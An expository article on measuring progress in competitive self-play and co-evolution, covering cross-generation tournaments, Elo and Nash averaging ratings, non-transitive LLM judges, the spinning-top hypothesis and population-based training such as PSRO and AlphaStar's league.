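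When one population's score rises, that population may have improved or its opponents may have got worse, as Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. A strong strategy can also look weak if researchers test it at a bad moment in a cycle, according to Shi, Xie and Li (2025) in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper looks hopeless against a generation that plays scissors.

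Researchers therefore distinguish three kinds of progress. An agent makes local progress when it improves against its current opponents, historical progress when it improves against the opponents its ancestors faced, and global progress when it improves against opponents in general, including ones it never met in training. An agent that cycles through strategies can keep making local progress forever without making historical or global progress.

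### Matches across generations

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed storing agents during training and matching each one against opponents from earlier generations. They called the resulting charts CIAO plots, for "current individual against ancestral opponents". The table shows what the seventh version of an agent would score on a ladder of skill and in rock-paper-scissors if every version played the best response to the one before it.

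| Opponent | Version 6 | Version 5 | Version 4 | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of skill | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| Rock-paper-scissors | win | loss | draw | win | loss | draw |

The repeating pattern in the second row shows cycling that a match against version 6 alone would not show. CIAO plots detect historical progress, but an agent may learn to counter every strategy its ancestors met and still lose to a new one. In 1998, for example, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano found that robots trained against an archive of all past champions kept improving against the archive but were less effective than robots trained without it.

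Nolfi and Floreano's measure, the master tournament, tests agents against opponents from later generations as well as earlier ones. An agent from generation 50 cannot have trained against opponents from generation 100, so if it does better against them than an agent from generation 40 does, that suggests global progress. Opponents from an independent run provide a stricter test, because later opponents from the same run may share habits particular to that run.

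Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, found the master tournament, which compares the champions of all generations with one another, too slow for their experiment. In the experiment, two simulated robots collected food, and the one with more energy won when they collided. Comparing two robots fairly took 288 games, so a master tournament over 500 generations would have taken about 36 million. They also objected that the master tournament counts victories without recording who lost. If A beats 499 of 500 opponents and B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A.

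A dominance tournament keeps a list of strategies, starting with the champion of the first generation. A later champion joins only if it beats every strategy already on the list. In rock-paper-scissors, if rock came first, paper would join, but scissors would not because it loses to rock, so the list would stop at two. In thirteen runs of the robot duel, the lists grew to between 11 and 19 strategies, with an average of about 15, so evolution had done more than cycle among a few strategies.

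The strict rule can also miss real improvement. In the disc game where agents gain 0.1 in skill at each step while they circle, every agent has more skill than the last, but only agents 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17 of the first 17 would join the list. List length is also a poor way to compare runs, because the fifteenth strategy in one run may lose to the tenth in another.

### Worst cases and outside tests

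An agent's exploitability is the most that any opponent can win against it. Measuring it can reveal a decline that doesn't show up in training matches, as it did in the disc game. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in fairly small games. In larger ones, they can freeze an agent and train an opponent to beat it. If the opponent succeeds, it has exposed a weakness, as happened with superhuman Go programs, but failure doesn't prove that the agent is sound, because the opponent may have needed more training. Exploitability can also fail to show progress. A beginner and a master who each have one fatal weakness are both fully exploitable, despite their difference in skill.

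Another approach is to keep some opponents fixed, as Pollack and Blair did when they tested their backgammon network against PUBEVAL. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes a poker experiment in which Jason Noble and Richard Watson wrote several strategies by hand and left them unchanged throughout evolution. Scores against a fixed opponent are comparable over time, but they stop being informative once every agent beats it. Randomly generated opponents are always new, but they don't get stronger.

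Tests on outside tasks remove the opponent, but they measure transfer, so a flat score does not show that an agent has stopped improving at its own game. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, learned to build shelters in the game but had no advantage when shelter building was a separate task.

### 150,000 generations of predators and prey

Simione and Nolfi applied several of these measures to simulated wheeled robots in a walled arena three metres across. Predators scored more the sooner they touched their prey, and prey scored more the longer they avoided being touched. The robots' neural networks evolved by random mutation and selection for 150,000 generations, whereas earlier experiments of this kind had run for a few hundred. They ran each experiment five times.

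In the plain algorithm, all 80 robots on one side trained against all 80 on the other. The main alternative trained ten robots against ten varied opponents for 100 generations. It then tested the robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80 from the old and new robots combined. This removed robots that had improved against their training opponents but become worse against the rest. A simplified version did the same but put less emphasis on choosing varied opponents and rewarding victories over strong ones.

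With the main algorithm, both predators and prey improved over the course of evolution, but the prey improved more, so the predators' scores against prey of their own generation fell. Judged only by those scores, the predators would have seemed to be getting worse. But predators from the final generation scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, compared with 0.25 against prey from their own generation. Prey from the final generation scored about 0.9 against the early predators and 0.75 against the final ones.

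To test for global progress, Simione and Nolfi matched robots from each period against opponents from generation 150,000. The table gives the last generation for which they reported global progress.

| Algorithm | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Simplified | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Plain | none | none |

With only five runs, the statistical tests could easily miss small gains, so progress may have continued beyond these dates. One of the 28 comparisons for the plain algorithm was positive, but this may be due to chance. Matches between robots from different algorithms support the same ranking. The main algorithm's predators caught the plain algorithm's prey more easily than prey from their own algorithm, and the main algorithm's prey escaped the plain algorithm's predators more easily than predators from their own.

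Simione and Nolfi also measured the complexity of the robots' behaviour as the variation in their speed and direction. Complexity rose with performance under the main and simplified algorithms but not under the plain one. But some improvements made behaviour simpler, so greater complexity alone is not a reliable sign of progress.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), from the same Italian research institute, compared four algorithms that all included some protection against cycling. Each algorithm ran ten times with the same amount of computation. The best predator and the best prey from each run then played every champion of the other side, including those from the other algorithms.

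| Algorithm | Source of opponents | Average score, predators | Average score, prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | All past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | A limited archive with weaker champions removed | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | One archive filled by ten separate populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Current opponents, some kept aside for testing | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four algorithms made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist, a later version of Simione and Nolfi's main algorithm, did so without setbacks. The comparison included no plain algorithm, and it used a newer learning rule and networks with better memory than the 2019 experiment, so it does not show how much of the progress came from the choice of opponents.

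Agents with good average scores could still have weaknesses. One Generalist predator did well against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when one prey moved back and forth. The study's goal was to improve average performance against all opponents, which is different from making an agent hard to exploit.

### How Elo ratings fail

A tournament produces a large table of results, and a rating system reduces it to one number per player. Under the Elo system, each game changes a player's rating as follows:

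new rating = old rating + *K*(*S* − *P*)

Here *S* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw, *P* is the score the ratings predicted, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. A 400-point rating gap corresponds to odds of ten to one. The ratings settle when every player's predicted total score matches its actual total. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that many different tables of results therefore lead to the same ratings.

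If rock, paper and scissors each play the other two once, each wins one match and loses one, so all three get the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match, although each pairing always has the same winner. If a second, identical scissors joins and everyone plays everyone else once, rock wins two of its three matches and paper wins only one, so rock is rated above paper even though neither plays any differently.

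| Player | Points from three games | Elo rating relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | +92 |
| Scissors | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second scissors | 1.5 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | −92 |

Rock has not changed, but it now ranks first because it won two of its three games. Elo also gives rock a 74% chance of beating paper, even though rock always loses to paper. A self-play training method that uses Elo to decide which agents to keep risks favouring whichever agent beats the most common type.

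Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar failure among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used only its value network beat one that used only its policy network in 70% of games. The policy version always beat the program Zen, which beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers, much like a position in the disc game, the resulting model predicted the right favourite in all three. But a model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit known results better, so this is weak evidence that it would predict new matches. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that adding copies of agents can still distort these ratings.

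### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to stop copies of agents from affecting the ratings. The method is based on a game in which two people each choose an agent from the pool, possibly at random, and win or lose according to how their agents do against each other. At the Nash equilibrium, each person uses a mixture of agents that no other choice can beat on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. An agent's rating is its average result against this mixture, measured in log-odds, where zero means an even chance of winning.

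In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture contains one third of each strategy, and all three have a rating of zero. If a second copy of scissors is added, the two copies split the original third, with one sixth each, and every rating stays at zero. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture consists of that agent alone, and every other agent's rating depends only on its results against that agent.

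The ratings can also change abruptly. Suppose A beats B in 82% of games, B beats C in 82%, and A beats C in 49.5%. The three form a strategic cycle, so all get a rating of zero. If A instead beats C in 50.5% of games, it has a winning record against both opponents, and the whole mixture shifts to A. B's rating drops to −1.5, although none of B's results have changed. With a limited number of games, luck could easily cause a difference of one percentage point.

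Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. One side chose the players and the other chose games that were hard for them. Humans tied for first place, which suggested that the usual averages had favoured AI agents by including many games that suited them.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a rating may depend on only a few tasks even when results from many are available. Users also cannot give an important task more weight by repeating it, because copies do not affect the rating. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user and is only as good as the pool of agents and tasks. A rating of zero therefore means that an agent breaks even on average against the best mixture in that pool, and adding a stronger agent can lower the rating. A related measure,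 relative population performance, compares whole populations instead of single agents.

Nash averaging does not try to predict individual matches. Bertrand and colleagues did, and argued that Elo's trouble goes beyond strategic cycles. Even without cycles, Elo can rank a player who beats everyone narrowly below one who wins more heavily. Their remedy gives each player two numbers, *u* and *v*. In a transitive game, they can choose every *v* to be positive, and the log-odds that player *i* beats player *j* are then:

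*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ*u*ⱼ = *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ/*v*ⱼ)

The ratio *u*/*v* ranks the players, and *v* affects how decisive their matches are. A player with the highest ratio but a small *v* beats everyone narrowly. If every *v* is 1, the formula reduces to Elo's.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that any table of win rates is a combination of several such two-number games, at most one of which is transitive. If the largest one is transitive, they regard the whole game as mainly transitive. They report that their method predicted results better than Elo in real games, including chess and StarCraft II. The method is therefore a useful check before treating a poor fit to Elo as proof that a game is cyclic.

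### Ranking language models by head-to-head comparison

Developers often rank language models by having another model judge which of two models' answers to the same question is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined whether these preferences are transitive, using AlpacaEval, a test that compares each model with the same reference model. If the preferences are not transitive, so that a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the ranking depends on which model is the reference. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper ranks above scissors when rock is the reference, even though scissors beats paper.

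The study recommends tournaments in which models face many opponents, so that a ranking depends less on one reference opponent. Elo ratings may still shift when someone adds copies, however. For example, a developer may enter several similar versions of one model, which would raise the rating of any model that tends to beat them. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes ratings that don't change when copies are added as valuable for evaluating language models, since many prompts test overlapping skills. It also notes that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of a voting method called maximal lotteries, extended to other kinds of results.

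*ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 was significantly non-transitive as a judge, and that an earlier attempt to fix this with six different prompt templates brought only limited improvement. It proposes cleaning the data used to train judges instead. Newer judges may be more consistent than GPT-4.

A judge's preferences between models can form a cycle even when the models' strengths do not. The models never act against each other, but the judge may favour accuracy in one comparison and style in another. A developer who accepts each new model because the judge prefers it to the last could still end up back at the first. Checking answers with a verifier, where one exists, would help show whether the models had improved.

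## Whether cycles shrink as players get stronger

If strategic cycles play a large role among a game's weak players and a small role among its strong ones, self-play may cycle between strategies for a while and then start to improve. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people play for enjoyment tend to have this pattern. If they are right, this would help explain how programs mastered chess and Go through self-play even though both games contain strategic cycles.

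### Games of skill

Czarnecki and colleagues reason that people who practise a game want to start beating those who don't, so a game worth playing needs a strong transitive part. Players also want a choice of styles. For example, some chess openings do well against particular replies without being better overall, so two equally strong players may struggle against different opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues expect such differences to matter less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill.

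"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" predicts few cycles among the weakest strategies as well as the strongest, because few strategies lose to everything. A plot with strength on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling on the horizontal axis is therefore narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top. The paper calls a game with this shape a Game of Skill. Rock-paper-scissors is not one.

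For games without chance or hidden information, such as chess and Go, part of the claim follows from an old result in game theory. Every such game has a perfect strategy, which at least breaks even against any opponent if the two play each side once. Since nothing beats it, it cannot belong to a strategic cycle, so cycles must eventually shrink at the highest levels of play. But the result doesn't establish how soon this happens, and perfect play in chess or Go may be far beyond any existing player. In poker or StarCraft II, where players have hidden information, every predictable strategy may have a counter, so cycles can continue among even the strongest predictable strategies.

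### A cycle of 2^1000 strategies in Go

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Their proof treats moves as a code.

They call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. With *n* bits, a player can announce any one of 2^*n* numbers. Now write down any table of wins, draws and losses for 2^*n* imaginary players, with the only condition that one player's win is the other's loss. The theorem states that the game contains strategies that produce exactly this table. They work as follows:

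1. Each strategy has its own number and a copy of the table.
2. Both players announce their numbers through their opening moves.
3. Each looks up the result that the table prescribes for the pair.
4. They play on to that result, and the prescribed loser loses on purpose.

Numbered strategies form a cycle if each one beats all those with lower numbers, except that the first beats the last. In Go, the players can split the board into two halves of 180 points, leaving the centre empty. Each player fills its own half in an order that encodes its strategy's number, and there are enough possible orders to send more than 1,000 bits. Black then resigns if its strategy is meant to lose to White's, or plays in the centre if it is meant to win.

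The same method gives 5.58 bits for noughts and crosses, enough for any table of 47 strategies. Ten minutes of StarCraft II allow at least 36,000 bits, because an agent can make 60 small movements per second, each visible to the opponent.

The theorem proves that cycles exist, but it includes no measure of skill, so it cannot show that cycles shrink as players get stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues place the theorem's strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top because those strategies often lose on purpose. But a StarCraft II agent could signal its identifying number through harmless movements and play as well as possible against any opponent that did not reply in code. It might then rank highly among ordinary players and still belong to the cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish the spinning-top shape.

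They also calculated how the theorem's guarantee changes with skill in noughts and crosses. Among players who search a fixed number of moves ahead, the guaranteed cycle became much shorter as the search got deeper. The calculation covers all strategies of this kind, so it does not depend on a sample. However, a player who searches further ahead has fewer moves to spare for sending signals, which lowers the guarantee even if other kinds of cycle remain. Rock-paper-scissors allows no signals, since the first move decides the game, yet it is entirely cyclic.

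### Layers and Nash clusters

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, the strategies of a game fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so all cycles stay within a layer. From the top down, the layers grow to some largest size and then shrink. In a game with five strategies, for example, one might beat all the others, three might beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and one might lose to all the others. The layers would then contain one, three and one strategies.

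Any game counts as layered if all its strategies go into a single layer, so the definition is useful only when there are many layers. Real strategies rarely separate neatly into layers, because a weak player may know one trick that beats a strong player. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use a looser method, Nash clustering, on a table of results between agents. They find the Nash equilibrium of the table and put every agent to which it gives positive probability into the first cluster. They then remove those agents, find the equilibrium of the rest, and repeat until no agents remain. If there are several equilibria, they take the one that spreads probability most evenly, as in Nash averaging.

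The clusters have a provable order. If two people each choose the best mixture of agents from their own cluster, the person with the earlier cluster does at least as well on average. A single agent from the later cluster may still beat an agent from the earlier one.

Cluster size is used to measure cycling. In the miniature example, the clusters match the layers, and the cluster of three contains the cycle. But agents that always draw with each other also share a cluster, even though they form no cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues note that their preference for evenly spread equilibria may make the top look wider than necessary.

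### Evidence from nine games

They applied the method to nine games: Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Hex on 3×3, Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4, noughts and crosses, a version of noughts and crosses in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. They did not apply it to chess or full-sized Go.

Noughts and crosses alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so the researchers had to sample strategies. For every game except StarCraft II, they began with 2,000 agents.

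| Type of agent | Number |
|---|---|
| Searches up to nine moves ahead and tries to win | 950 |
| Searches up to nine moves ahead and tries to lose | 900 |
| Chooses moves by running 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations | 150 |

Each setting had fifty versions with different random seeds, which could lead to different moves. Every pair of agents played twice, swapping sides. The researchers then removed any agent whose results were identical to another's, which left about 1,000 agents per game on average. In all nine games, the clusters were largest among agents of middling strength and smaller towards the weakest and strongest.

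The choice of agents could have produced much of this shape. The researchers included the deliberate losers to find the narrow bottom. At the top, many agents used the random seed only when their search did not reach the end of the game, so stronger agents had fewer ways to differ. A game of noughts and crosses lasts at most nine moves, so the fifty versions of an agent that searches nine moves ahead may all play alike. Removing duplicates would then leave few agents at the top.

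A game that Czarnecki and colleagues built from random numbers raises a more serious doubt. The payoff between agents *i* and *j* is

*f*(*i*, *j*) = *S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ + ½(*W*ᵢⱼ − *W*ⱼᵢ)

Here *S* is an agent's skill, drawn from a bell curve, and the *W* terms are random adjustments for each pairing. This game also has the spinning-top shape, although the adjustments are just as large among the best agents as among average ones. Most agents have middling skill, so an average agent has many near-equals to form cycles with, while the best agents have few. Large clusters can therefore appear in the middle even if the cyclic part does not shrink as skill rises.

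The StarCraft II data come from 900 agents that AlphaStar produced during training, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the shape may reflect AlphaStar's training more than the game. The earliest agents seem to lose on purpose because later agents trained to beat them, and the early agents never trained to defend themselves.

Some results do support the hypothesis. The method did not find a spinning top in every game. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing with strength, because the areas are interchangeable and a strong player has to vary which ones get the most coins. A poker game with three cards gave a similar result. Both games involve hidden choices or hidden cards, so cycles could be expected among their strongest players. But the researchers listed every strategy in these games instead of building search agents, which may partly explain the different shape. They also found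 a spinning top in a small invented game after listing all 161 strategies, which shows that the shape can occur without sampling.

A fairer test would use equal numbers of independently trained agents at each level of skill and measure what share of closely matched trios form a cycle. In the game of random numbers, that share would stay about the same at every level. If the hypothesis is right, the share should fall towards the highest levels of skill.

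### Similar players form fewer cycles

Cycles may also become rare among strong players because strong players resemble one another. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, showed that a population of sufficiently similar agents usually has a clear order from best to worst, as long as an agent's results change smoothly as the agent changes.

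The disc game shows why. Take two agents close to the point (1, 0), with *v* at (1 + *a*, *b*) and *w* at (1 + *c*, *d*). The payoff to *v* is

*φ*(*v*, *w*) = (*d* − *b*) + (*ad* − *bc*)

The first bracket is a difference between two ratings, so it is transitive. Only the second can produce cycles, and it contains products of small numbers. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are around 0.1, the first bracket is typically around 0.1 and the second around 0.01. Making the agents ten times more alike shrinks the first bracket tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

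At the centre of the disc, the transitive term is zero and the payoff consists entirely of products, so cycles persist however similar the agents are. Cebra and Strang prove that cycles can persist in this way when a population with several traits gathers around an equilibrium in the interior of the space of possible agents. Cycles normally disappear if the population gathers at the edge of that space instead.

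In Cebra and Strang's model of natural selection, a population without mutation can become steadily more uniform, so competition may reduce the number of cycles observed even when the game allows many. This makes it harder to interpret a finding of few cycles among the strongest players. If the best chess players study the same openings, they may form few cycles even though very different players of the same strength would form many. Cebra and Strang mention that Go was considered highly transitive until researchers found agents that beat superhuman programs but lost to amateurs.

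Self-play has the same problem. Because successive versions of an agent are usually similar, each of a few in a row may beat the ones before it, even if later versions lose to much earlier ones over the whole run.

### Chess and Xiangqi

Human games cover far more complicated play than search agents on tiny boards. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, sampled from more than a billion games on two internet chess sites, Lichess and FICS. They measured cycling through Nash clusters and by counting cycles of three, and found a spinning top, with the most cycling at middle skill levels and less near the top. They also report that players tended to find it harder to raise their ratings at levels with more cycling. That fits the idea that cycles slow learning, although players may get stuck there for other reasons. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*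 cites the chess results as a violation of transitivity in the game for which Elo designed his ratings.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found the same shape in Xiangqi (Chinese chess), using over 10,000 games from an online platform. They grouped players by Elo rating and averaged the results between each pair of groups. The largest clusters and most of the three-way cycles were in the middle of the rating range.

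This evidence is weaker than it looks. When two groups had not played each other, Li and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicted, and Elo's predictions never contain a cycle. Few people have very high or very low ratings, so missing results were probably most common at both ends of the scale, where the hypothesis predicts few cycles. Luck may also have created cycles elsewhere. With 100 groups, for example, the 4,950 pairs would have averaged only about two games each. Grouping can also hide cycles, because three players with the same rating who beat each other in a ring count as one player.

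Li and colleagues also looked for a cycle in self-play. They took three successive versions of a Xiangqi program trained in the style of AlphaZero and had each pair play at least 100 games. The first version beat the second with a probability of 0.62, and the second beat the third with 0.54. They report 0.63 for the remaining pair, evidently for the third version beating the first, although their text names the wrong winner. If each pair played only 100 games, the 0.54 could easily be luck, so the cycle is plausible but not certain. Confirming it would show that AlphaZero's method can produce cycles even in a game without hidden information, but not how common they are at each level of strength.

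Bertrand and colleagues place real games on a spectrum from fully transitive to fully cyclic. Their method looks for the largest component in a whole table of players, so a single result cannot show whether cycles shrink with skill. Researchers could apply it separately to weak, intermediate and strong players to find out. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the hypothesis directly, and nobody has yet tested it in large games such as full-sized Go with independently trained agents at every level.

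### When cycles slow progress and when they stop it

The disc-game agents that gained 0.1 in skill at every step while circling are an invented illustration, but they show what forecasters would need to measure. An agent's margin over its ancestor *n* steps back is

0.1*n* + sin(90*n*°)

The first term is the skill gained since then. The second is the cyclic part, which repeats the sequence 1, 0, −1, 0.

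The table shows which ancestors still beat the agent at this and other rates of gain, and when the cyclic part is one fifth as large.

| Skill gained per step | Size of cyclic part | Ancestors that beat the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 and 7 steps back |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 steps back |
| 0 | 1 | every fourth one, for ever |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 steps back |

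A player stops losing to an ancestor once the number of steps between them exceeds the size of the cyclic part divided by the skill gained per step. A cyclic part therefore delays progress against old opponents if skill keeps rising at a steady rate, and blocks it permanently if skill stops rising. The second and last rows have the same losses because the cyclic part and the gain per step are both one fifth as large in the last row. Strong players often improve more slowly than weak ones, so even if cycles shrink near the top, they may take just as many steps to outgrow.

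The example also assumes that the agent gains skill at every step, which self-play does not guarantee. In the first row, the agent beats its predecessor by 1.1, and 1.0 of that comes from the cycle, so a learner rewarded for beating its predecessor could get most of the reward without becoming more skilled. When the cyclic part is 0.2, skill contributes a third of the margin, so training rewards skill more consistently.

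A learner may also get stuck before it reaches a level where cycles are small. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated learners on their samples from the nine games. Each learner started with the weakest agents and repeatedly added the weakest agent that could beat its stored opponents on average. Learners with few stored opponents cycled in every game, but those with more usually reached the best strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that imitating humans or using search lets a learner start higher up and avoid much of the wide middle. This might explain why AlphaGo Zero, which used search from the beginning, learned so smoothly, but only if full-sized Go has the shape they propose.

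A researcher has to keep old agents long enough to tell slow progress from none. In the example, an agent that gains 0.05 per step and one that gains nothing both lose to their ancestors from 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 steps back. Their losses first differ at the ancestor from 23 steps back.

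## Training against a population of opponents

Old agents are useful for measuring progress and can also serve as training opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the move that beats the latest version of a learner beats some earlier versions and loses to others. Methods that train against a population differ in which agents they store and how often the learner plays each one.

### Halls of fame and fictitious play

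In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed using a hall of fame to counter cycling in simulated evolution. The hall of fame stores the best individual of every generation. New individuals play a sample of these old champions as well as their current rivals, so a lineage that can no longer beat an old champion scores lower.

The other was competitive fitness sharing, which changes how much a win counts. Each opponent is worth one point, divided among all the members of the population that beat it. If nine members beat opponent X, each earns a ninth of a point, while a member that is the only one to beat opponent Y earns the whole point. That member may survive even if it loses to most other opponents, so the population keeps a member that can beat Y.

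Fictitious play, an older method from game theory, was published by George Brown in 1951. The learner plays the best response to an even mixture of everything it has played so far. Suppose it starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and, when two moves are equally good, picks the one it did not just play. It plays rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, then keeps cycling through the moves in that order, playing each three times in a row. After 12 rounds it has played rock 4 times, paper 5 times and scissors 3 times. After 300 rounds the counts are 100, 101 and 99.

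The learner never stops cycling, but an even mixture of its stored versions approaches the equilibrium, as it always does in two-player zero-sum games. However, this mixture gives the earliest and weakest versions as much weight as the latest ones, so a strong learner spends much of its training on opponents it already beats.

### Response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described a more general method, policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is any procedure that finds an approximate best response, such as reinforcement learning with a neural network. The method works as follows:

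1. Start with one or more policies.
2. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of stored policies, such as its Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the store and return to step 2. Stop when no new policy can beat the mixture.

Starting from rock alone, the method solves rock-paper-scissors in three rounds.

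| Round | Stored policies | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | +1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper every time | scissors | +1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | nothing beats the mixture | 0 |

Simple self-play would now return to rock. The response oracle stops because it has to beat all three at once, and no strategy can.

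In round 2, the equilibrium mixture is all paper, which always loses to scissors, so it is as exploitable as rock was in round 1. The store has still improved, because its owner could limit the average loss to one third of a point by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore measure a population by the exploitability of its least exploitable mixture. In the example, this measure falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0. They prove that with exact best responses, it reaches zero after a finite number of rounds in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

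The method may have to add an enormous number of strategies. Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case it has to add every strategy in the game, as in rock-paper-scissors, but they cite evidence that far fewer are enough in many longer games.

Several older methods are special cases of this one, each with a different mixture in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest stored policy gives simple self-play, and weighting all stored policies equally gives fictitious play. An equilibrium mixture may leave out most of the stored policies, so a policy trained against it may play badly against opponents that behave differently from those in the mixture. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy at least a small chance of being chosen.

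### Why a larger population cannot be weaker

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to compare whole populations. Two people each own a population, and each sends in one agent, possibly chosen at random. If both choose as well as they can, the first person's average result is the relative population performance:

RPP(*P*, *Q*) = max_*p* min_*q* Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ*φ*(*v*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the first person sends agent *v*ᵢ from population *P*, and *q*ⱼ is the probability that the second sends *w*ⱼ from *Q*. If *P* contains only rock and *Q* only paper, the result is −1. Adding scissors to *P* changes the result to +1, but adding a second copy of rock instead leaves it at −1.

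A method that only adds agents can't make a population do worse by this measure, because the owner can ignore the new agents and keep choosing as before. More generally, a population does at least as well as any other whose mixtures it can reproduce. But adding agents may not improve the result either. For example, adding a thousand copies of rock to a population that already contains rock leaves the result unchanged.

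Two populations can also tie when one is more skilled than the other. In the disc game, three agents spaced evenly around the rim tie with three agents placed halfway to the centre, because each trio can be mixed into the equilibrium. Yet the outer trio can win twice as much against an opponent that stays at one point of the disc. A response oracle that has found the inner trio converges instead of cycling, but it also stops learning, because nothing beats that trio's equilibrium mixture.

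### Rectified Nash response

Balduzzi and colleagues designed rectified Nash response to continue past this point. In each round, every agent in the equilibrium mixture gets a successor, which trains only against the members of the mixture that its parent beats or ties. In the disc game, this pushes each member of the inner trio outwards, so it wins by more. Training each one against the member that beats it would push all three inwards and make them more alike.

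They tested rectified Nash response on Colonel Blotto and on differentiable Lotto, a similar but smoother game. In Lotto, each player spreads one unit of resources over several points on a map, and customers favour the nearest points. Rectified Nash response beat self-play, fictitious play and the equilibrium-based response oracle on relative population performance across a wide range of training budgets. The budgets counted the training of new agents but not the matches needed to fill in the table.

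Balduzzi and colleagues also note that rectified Nash response can fail if every agent has its own weakness and the trick that exploits it works on no other agent. The method will then keep finding such tricks and produce a large population of narrow specialists. Results in other games have also been less favourable. When Yao and colleagues tested the method on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid at the same time, it won only 39% of games against the ordinary response oracle. They point out that it may also stop without finding an equilibrium.

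### How many opponents are enough

A learner cannot store every strategy in a large game. Czarnecki and colleagues worked out how many it needs to store in a layered game, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Their learner keeps a fixed number of opponents and repeatedly replaces one of them with a strategy that beats them all.

They proved that this process reaches the best strategies if the population is at least as large as the widest layer. Once a member has got past the widest layer, the population only needs to be as large as the strongest layer any member has reached. (They call this the "lowest" layer the population occupies because they number layers from the top.) Once the population contains a whole layer, the next strategy must come from a higher one, because a strategy that beats every stored opponent cannot come from a weaker layer or already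 be in the population.

Suppose the middle layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, with a single better strategy above them. A learner that stores only one opponent may cycle through the three forever, while one that stores all three has to find the better strategy. Storing two would also work here, because none of the three beats both of the others. The theorem therefore gives a sufficient population size, but not always the smallest one.

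The theorem is hard to use in practice. Czarnecki and colleagues know of no simple way to measure the widest layer without searching the whole game, and anyone who could search the whole game could solve it directly. They also prove that Go contains a cycle of 2^1000 strategies. A cycle must fit inside one layer, so Go has a layer at least that large. A learner that started below it could never store enough opponents, so the guarantee helps only learners that start higher up.

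### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar on the video game StarCraft II in a league of twelve learning agents. These agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the stored opponents they trained against.

| Agent | Number | Trained against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Main agents and past players, especially those that often beat it | To become the final program |
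| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents only | To expose weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | Past players, especially those that often beat it | To expose weaknesses shared by the whole league |

Exploiters did not have to play well in general. The researchers periodically reset these agents to a network that imitated human players, which kept them searching for new weaknesses. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

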